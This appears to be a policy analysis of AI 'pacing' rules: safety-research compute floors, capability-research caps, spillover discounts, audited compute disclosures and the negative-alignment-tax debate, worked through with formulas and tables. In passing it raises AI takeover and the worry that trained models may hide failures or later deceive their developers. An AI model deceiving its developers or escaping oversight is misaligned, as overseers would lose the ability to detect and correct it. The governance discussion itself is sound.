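| Discounted credit | 14.4 points | 10 points | 2.8 points |
| Cap ten points below the current level | 0 to 10 points | 9.5 to 10 points | 9.5 to 10 points |

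When all the compute for safety research comes from capability research, the discount exactly offsets spillover. Moving one unit of compute to RLHF removes one unit of capability research, but spillover restores 0.6 of it, and the firm receives 0.4 of credit. The firm therefore loses one point of effective capability compute for every point of credit, whichever project it picks. It gains no capability by choosing projects with more spillover, although it may still prefer the project that customers will pay for.

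The discount works much worse if customers give up half the chips. A unit of RLHF then removes only 0.5 units of capability research and adds back 0.6, so it speeds up capability progress and still earns credit. To correct for this, the regulator would have to discount by χ/φ instead of χ, and RLHF would then earn no credit. But φ depends on what the firm would have done with the chips without the rule, which the firm may not know.

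A discount also needs good estimates of χ, but the firm will usually know more about its projects than the regulator does. If the regulator puts χ at 0.2 for a project whose true rate is 0.5, the firm earns ten points of credit with 12.5 points of compute and loses only 6.25 points of effective capability compute. Even honest mistakes would not average out, because firms would choose more of the projects whose χ the regulator had underestimated.

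### A definition of capabilities activities

A regulator needs less information to classify projects than to discount them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for rules that restrict how much compute companies use to improve capability. They want it to meet three conditions. Cutting the compute used for these activities should slow AI progress substantially. The cut should still slow progress substantially if companies adjust or redescribe their work to stay out of the category. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

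That last condition is a strong argument for classification over discounts. Two experts might agree that preference training belongs with capability research but disagree about its χ, with one estimating 0.2 and the other 0.8. Classification doesn't require them to agree on χ, but a discount would require settling such disagreements for every large project.

The simplest definition that meets all three conditions would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some work because companies can then use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exempt categories include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If it proves too hard to judge what belongs in these categories, they suggest dropping one or both exemptions. A cap would still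 work without the safety exemption, but a floor would not, because it has to define the safety research it requires.

Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than wrongly exempt capability research, because the second mistake can have a much larger effect. Suppose capability research is capped at 15% of compute, and three points of real safety research wrongly count toward the cap, leaving 12% for capability research. By Gan's formula, with a 50% reference share and no spillover, the pace falls from 55% of normal to 49%. Now suppose the regulator wrongly exempts a kind of work with a χ of 0.6. The exempt category has no upper limit, so the firm could put 30% of its compute there and gain 18 points of effective capability compute, more than the cap allows. The pace would then be 81% of normal.

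This preference makes sense if the main aim is delay, but someone who mainly wants more safety research may care more about the three lost points than about a somewhat faster pace.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This keeps the system manageable but leaves out discoveries such as RLHF, which needed so little compute that a regulator counting chip-hours would have mostly overlooked it. Any rule based on compute has this weakness, however carefully it defines its categories.

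### Compute disclosures and audits

Compute is fairly easy to count. As Gan notes, cloud providers can tell whether a workload is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. A rule that requires a minimum share of compute for customers is therefore easier to audit than one that requires a minimum share for safety.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all proposals for slowing AI depend on auditors confirming that the compute they can see is doing what the company reports, and that the company has no other compute in use. Even a rule that only requires safeguards depends on this, because a company without them must stop some activity, and someone has to check that it has stopped.

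Larsen and Dean describe how such disclosures could work. The company would keep a log of everything that runs on its chips. For research jobs, the log would include the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the workloads into capability and non-capability work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third party would audit them.

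Taken literally, their rule that work with any capability benefit counts as capability research would cover the hacking test above and probably most safety research. But they also describe non-capability research as having minimal capability effects, a looser standard that an auditor would probably have to use. They say the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't classify work with large capability effects as non-capability research.

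In one example, capability research takes 64% of compute and non-capability research takes 4%. Another 2% goes to serving customers whose conversations are later used in training, which brings the capability total to 66%. This spillover comes from ordinary product use, so a rule limited to research would not apply to it.

The company would also publish short descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the non-capability compute were misclassified, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 45% for one sample and close to 100% over six months of fortnightly samples. But readers may not recognize a misclassified project from its description. For example, they may not know which category "training a judge of research plans" belongs in.

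Larsen and Dean want the disclosure to go through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and move later to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect executives who could be liable for errors to check the numbers more carefully.

They don't think the basic version could reliably verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to report favorable numbers. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a 15% cap would in effect be a 21% cap, and by Gan's formula the slowdown would fall from 45% to 35%. With the same error, a 25% floor that takes all its compute from capability research would slow progress by 15% instead of 22.5%. The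 floor loses a larger fraction of its effect because its effect is smaller to begin with.

Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. Nobody has built the system yet, so the 6% is a forecast of how well it would work.

### Caps compared with floors

A cap on capability research removes the problem of the funding split because it sets the capability share directly. The slowdown is nearly the same whether the firm uses the freed compute for customers, safety research or both.

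Larsen and Dean expect the 15% cap to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In Gan's model, the same cap adds about nine months to the 18-month timetable for a developer that starts with 64% of its compute in capability research. Both estimates depend on how strongly research responds to compute. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

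A cap does not guarantee more safety research. In a second illustration, Larsen and Dean reduce capability research from 64% to 19% of compute. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while safeguard classifiers and non-capability research each rise from 4% to 11%. Only about seven of the 45 points cut from capability research go to safety research, and a real company could shift all 45 to customers.

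A cap can even reduce mixed safety work. Suppose a capped firm has three points of compute left and could use them for oversight research with a χ of 0.4 or for ordinary capability research. Both count equally against the cap, but the oversight research yields 1.8 points less effective capability compute. A firm that wants capability will drop the oversight research unless customers want the result. Adding a floor for narrow safety work would protect some safety research, but not mixed work like this.

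Lifland gives another reason to restrict research as a whole. If a rule only delays large training runs, researchers keep finding better methods, and progress may jump when training resumes. Safety discoveries that improve capability would add to those unused methods. A cap on all capability compute slows experiments as well as training runs.

Another approach is a deployment lag, which would require companies to use older models for AI research, say ones that are at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, since a cap slows progress at once and a lag has longer-term benefits. A lag would also postpone one form of spillover. If safety training made a new model a better programmer, the company could not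 use that model for research until the lag had passed, though its researchers could apply what they had learned immediately.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls limits on inputs such as compute easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before they go further, and with limits on the speed of progress itself.

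### Moving resources above a risk threshold

In an August 2026 report, IFP proposes starting from the dangerous research instead of the safe research. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers, building new applications, or making further automation safer. The safety work could concern the models themselves or society's resilience, such as better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

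This would treat the four projects differently from a floor. For a feature-finding tool, regulation would depend on whether the company was using automated researchers in one of the specified risky ways to build it, not on whether the tool counts as safety research. If the company wasn't, the work could continue without restriction. RLHF for helpfulness might count as a desirable use, because it makes a product easier for the public to use. The rule would therefore allow a lot of spillover below the threshold. IFP accepts this because it wants to avoid slowing the spread of AI's benefits and thinks a paced form of automated research might still improve capabilities much faster than today.

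The rule depends on knowing which research is dangerous, and IFP acknowledges that both automated AI research and its risks are understudied. If regulators set the threshold too high, the rule would do nothing until a company had automated most of its research. IFP's work on resilience has the advantage that a better vaccine factory or a more secure power grid would probably add very little to the capability of AI models, so compute moved to this work should have a low χ.

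### What strict rules cost

A narrow definition excludes some of the most useful safety research, such as work on reward hacking and oversight. The harm from excluding work depends on whether firms would do it without credit. Every large developer already does RLHF for helpfulness because customers want it, so denying it credit does little harm to safety. But a team building a feature-finding tool with no clear use in a product may need the credit to get any chips at all. By that reasoning, a floor should be strictest about work that firms have commercial reasons to do, even if its χ is no higher than that of other mixed work.

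Disputes over individual cases would also cause problems. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes rules under which auditors decide whether a company's argument for a model's safety is convincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgments and tend to give in to pressure to continue. Discounts for individual projects would have the same problem, because nobody has measured χ well for any kind of safety research. Fixed discounts for broad classes, such as 0.6 for all preference training, would leave less to argue about, but a firm could still choose the projects with the most spillover in each class.

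Measuring capability directly would avoid some judgments about what counts as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would have the government track frontier capabilities with an index that includes private tests, and adjust the minimum shares for customers and safety accordingly. If spillover made progress faster than expected, the government could raise the minimums without knowing which project was responsible. But the correction would come late, because spillover shows up in the index only after someone has trained a better model.

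The choice of measure also affects which spillovers a limit would catch. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and called loss an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would miss gains from RLHF and from training reasoning models. It would be better at catching spillovers from interpretability into model architecture, such as H3.

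Requiring firms to publish their safety research would also reduce the need for judgments, but it would let rivals benefit from the capability spillover. A regulator using a discount would then have to count every developer's gains. In the earlier example of three equal labs that share all their findings, a χ of 0.2 would justify a discount of 0.6, so the project would earn half as much credit as it would if the results stayed private.

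Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow their Chinese rivals, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Publishing safety research would weaken this effect wherever the research improved capability. Publishing only short descriptions of a sample of projects, as Larsen and Dean suggest, would reveal much less. An independent auditor would then have to judge the code and results that the public could not see.

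## Whether spillover defeats the purpose of a floor

Whether a floor should allow some spillover depends on what its supporters want from it. They may want to delay dangerous capabilities, to learn more about safety before those capabilities arrive, or to make safety affordable for competing firms. The same spillover can hurt one of these aims and help another.

### What a floor is for

Delay is valuable in itself if people outside the AI companies need time. Larsen and Dean would use the year that a cap might gain to set up a more durable policy, such as an international agreement, and negotiators would need that time however well safety research was going. Spillover counts fully against this aim, so if it cancels 23% of a delay, the negotiators lose 23% of their extra time.

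*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower capability progress so that work on preventing risk can keep up, and for good use of the time gained. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if progress becomes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety research before a stronger one replaces it.

Spillover takes away some of that time, but the extra safety research still happens. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety research:

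learning per month = ½ + ½ × √(s / s₀)

At the reference share, s₀, of 5%, the developer learns 1 unit a month, or 18 units in the 18 months before AI outperforms top experts. Suppose a floor raises the share to 15% at the expense of capability research. Without spillover, the developer then learns 1.37 units a month for 19.3 months, or 26.3 units in total. With χ at 0.2, it has only 19.0 months and learns 25.9 units. Spillover cancels 23% of the delay in this example, but only about 5% of the extra learning.

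Spillover could even increase learning by giving safety researchers better tools. In the example, they would need to learn only 1.6% faster to make up for the lost time, and an agent that runs their experiments reliably might speed them up that much. But the agent has to help safety research more than other models of similar capability would, because any capability advance brings more useful models sooner but leaves less time to use them before dangerous ones arrive.

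Delay without learning can also do harm. In Gan's model, part of the danger builds up every month that a risky AI system is in use. If safety research produced no new knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research would only prolong that exposure and make a catastrophe more likely.

The remaining aim, affordability, concerns competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that firms probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the upfront costs are high and much of the benefit goes to others. It suggests that mandatory insurance could concentrate this research, perhaps in a single organization. A floor would instead require every covered firm to do some of it.

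A floor requires firms to do safety research but not to use the results. Suppose the research produces a safeguard that makes agents 5% slower. A careful company that adopts it loses customers to a careless one that doesn't. If the same method also sped agents up by 8%, more than offsetting the slowdown, both companies would want it. In that case spillover helps, because it gives firms a reason to use the results.

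### Four floors compared

Suppose a government is choosing among four versions of a 15% floor. All the added compute comes from capability research, but each version favors different projects. The delays follow from the earlier formula, while the spillover rates and safety gains are invented. The last column shows how many serious failures the research prevents in the first models that outperform top experts.

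| Floor | χ | Delay | Serious failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.3 months | 30% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 months | 30% |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 month | 40% |
| D | 0.2 | 1.0 month | 20% |

Floors A and B make models equally safe. If the government wants delay, it should choose A, which provides almost twice as much. If it wants learning, it has no reason to prefer either, since developers are equally well prepared when the dangerous models arrive, although researchers under B have less time and must learn about 3% faster to get there. If it wants competing firms to adopt safety methods, B is probably better, because its methods also improve products.

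Floors C and D cause equal delay, so a government that cares only about delay would be indifferent between them, even though C prevents twice as many failures. C is better for learning, and also for affordability if its methods cost no more to use than D's. If C's methods required a second model to check every action, competing firms might adopt only D's.

### The case that spillover undermines a floor

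Spillover is most damaging when the floor causes little delay to begin with. A 15% floor adds at most 1.3 months of delay in Gan's model, and if customers supply most of the compute, even modest spillover can turn the delay into a speed-up. A supporter who wants time for negotiations could reasonably conclude that such a floor isn't worth having.

There is also an argument about judgment. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has proposed weighing safety gains against faster progress:

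value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is how much safety progress a person would give up to avoid one unit of acceleration. If X is below 9, a project that produces ten units of safety and one of acceleration is better than one that produces one unit of safety and no acceleration. A critic replied that a sound goal can be a poor rule for everyday decisions, because people are unsure about the effects of their work, feel pressure from competitors and tend to find reasons for projects they already want to do. The critic therefore wanted safety researchers to aim for as little measurable capability gain as possible. Regulators face similar pressure from companies, which is a reason to count doubtful cases as capability research, as Westover and Sheffield prefer.

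Christiano argues that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. Floor C, for example, prevents ten percentage points more failures than floor A but gives up 0.3 months of delay. By Christiano's formula, A is therefore better only if X, the value of a month of delay, is more than about 33 percentage points. Nobody has a well-supported value for X, and Christiano complained that people who stressed spillover had not offered reasonable rough calculations.

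Christiano objects to building larger models sooner in order to study their safety problems. Researchers can study those problems later, when such models exist anyway, whereas a permanent rule against safety work with capability benefits would prevent some of that work from ever being done. A floor could follow the same distinction by counting research on reward hacking in existing models but not training a stronger model in order to study it.

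### Whether spillover is too small to matter

Christiano has estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety, and none of them worried about spillover, overall progress would speed up by less than 1%. He starts from a guess that 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by about 3%, since researchers crowd into the same problems and progress also depends on compute. Safety researchers would add less because they are not trying to speed up progress.

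The guess of 3% implies that progress grows with roughly the 0.31 power of the number of researchers, since 1.10^0.31 is about 1.03. The effect of safety researchers stays below 1% if each advances capability less than about a third as much as a capability researcher does (χ below about 0.33), so χ could be well above Gan's 0.2 and still meet this limit. The effect on overall progress is small mainly because there are few safety researchers and returns diminish.

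One objection was that people concerned about safety have produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, with RLHF as the main example and H3 as a possible sign of more to come. Christiano replied that companies have gained more from spending on larger models than from clever ideas. On this view, safety-minded people sped up AI mostly by helping to train GPT-3, which was deliberate capability work, not a by-product of safety research. How much RLHF mattered remains in dispute. But even if safety researchers advanced capability as much as capability researchers do, the speed-up would be only 3% by Christiano's numbers. To exceed that, they would have to be better at capability research than the people who do it full-time.

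A large floor changes the result because safety research would no longer be a small part of the total. Anthropic, whose safety research recently used about 6% of its research compute, expects its published measurements to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. Gan's reference case has one unit of safety compute for every ten of capability compute, which is close to Christiano's 10%. The table applies a χ of one third to larger safety shares, using both Christiano's implied exponent and Gan's exponent of ½. Gan's may suit a compute floor better, since Christiano expects low returns partly because extra researchers would not bring extra chips.

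| Safety and capability shares | Speed-up from spillover, exponent 0.31 | Speed-up from spillover, exponent ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% (no floor) | 1% | 2% |
| 25% and 30% (capability research pays for the floor) | 8% | 13% |
| 25% and 5% (the AI Futures Project's two minimums) | 36% | 63% |

Assumptions that give a speed-up of 1 to 2% today therefore give 8 to 63% under the larger floors. Comparing spillover with all AI progress is also misleading, because supporters of delay care how much of the slowdown the spillover cancels. By the rule of thumb, a χ of one third cancels about a third of the slowdown if the floor's resources all come from capability research, and about two thirds if half come from customers. These fractions apply even when the floor is so small that its spillover barely affects overall progress.

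Research by AI agents would further weaken the assumption that safety researchers are few, since a developer can run as many copies as it has chips for. Returns to additional research would probably still diminish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight times. These figures imply exponents of 0.43 and 0.33, slightly above Christiano's 0.31. Anthropic's estimate is about 40 times, which the post considers much too pessimistic about the benefit of faster work. Returns to additional agents could be lower still, because adding researchers is more likely to duplicate work than speeding up existing ones.

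Agents also work on whatever a company assigns them, so the assumption that safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress depends on the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that automation may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure. Companies might then give agents the safety tasks that are easiest to score, such as making coding agents more reliable, and those tasks tend to have more spillover.

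But automation could also lower χ, which compares the capability gains from safety research with those from capability research. If agents doubled what a chip achieves in capability research but raised the capability gains from safety research by only half, a χ of 0.2 would fall to 0.15. Christiano's estimate is plausible for a small safety community that chooses its own projects, but it gives little reassurance about a 25% floor, with or without agents.

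### The case for a negative alignment tax

Supporters of a negative alignment tax welcome spillover. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that companies will keep building more capable AI because so much money is at stake, so the most useful safety methods are the ones companies need in order to compete. A careless company has no reason to adopt a method just because it has no drawbacks. Ideally, a method would eliminate the risk of catastrophe and improve performance so much that no serious developer could leave it out.

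The post's main example is RLHF. Every major lab adopted it because it made their models better, including some labs that, according to the post, probably hardly care about alignment. The post also expresses hope for systems whose goals include the interests of other agents, since that might make them both safer and better at cooperating. A reader suggested large sets of artificial training examples that demonstrate good values, which companies might accept because they want artificial training data anyway. The post describes the general idea as speculative.

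The argument's central weakness is that companies may be able to separate the useful part of a method from the safe part. One reader gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer could have the agent check only whether its plan will work. Checking for ethical consequences as well would take slightly longer, so developers would still have a small incentive to skip it. The authors replied that in some methods, such as RLHF, the two benefits are inseparable. Yet Anthropic's early experiments used separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a careless developer could use mostly the helpfulness data.

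Another objection is that "alignment tax" has several meanings. It can mean how much safety work reduces a model's usefulness on average, or how much harder it is to build very powerful AI that is safe than very powerful AI that is dangerous. The tax can be negative in the first sense but large and positive in the second. Suppose every safety project makes today's models 1% more useful, but a safe superhuman system would take ten years to build and a dangerous one five. Companies would gladly use the safety research but could still build the dangerous system first.

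Some critics think that commercially attractive safety methods make the problem worse. They argue that RLHF teaches models to avoid actions that people recognize as bad, so the remaining failures may be harder to notice, and that better products encourage companies to build more AI. Others have replied that without such training, frontier models would readily explain how to make weapons, which could also contribute to a disaster. Both effects are possible, because a method can prevent misuse now without revealing whether a model would later deceive its developers.

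A floor is least necessary for research with a negative alignment tax, because firms have the strongest commercial reasons to do it. Exploratory work is an exception. If nine projects in ten fail and the tenth improves every developer's models, a firm that pays for all ten alone may lose money even though the industry gains. A floor could fund such projects, and spillover would help the successful method spread.

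### Answering spillover with a higher floor

If some spillover is unavoidable, the government could require more safety research to make up for it. Lifland and colleagues would start with a floor of around 5%, low enough that they would accept the result even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research. The government would adjust the publication rules until the compute was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the floor to perhaps 25%. Alternatively, they suggest that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using the capability findings in its own models, and that the floor depend on that estimate. ptd would also raise the safety share over time, but in response to growing capability.

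To model their two minimums, Lifland and colleagues assume that the 25% for safety speeds up capability as much as another 5% for capability research would. This is a χ of 0.2, the rate that Gan uses. To restore the intended slowdown despite spillover, the required increase in the safety share is approximately

required increase = planned increase × φ / (φ − χ)

If χ is 0.2, a government that had planned to raise safety research's share of compute by ten percentage points would need to raise it by 12.5, to 17.5%, to get about the same delay as without spillover. This assumes that all the added compute comes from capability research. By the learning formula above, developers would then complete 9.6 extra units of learning before AI outperformed top experts, compared with 8.3 under the original floor without spillover. Spillover with a higher floor can therefore produce more learning than no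 spillover, although capability researchers give up more compute.

The correction becomes much larger when developers take some of the added safety compute from customers. If half of it comes from capability research, a planned increase of ten points has to become 16.7. If a quarter does, the increase has to be 50 points, which would put more than half of all compute into safety research. If a fifth or less does, no floor is high enough, and a government that wanted delay would have to stop developers from taking the compute from customers or limit capability research directly.
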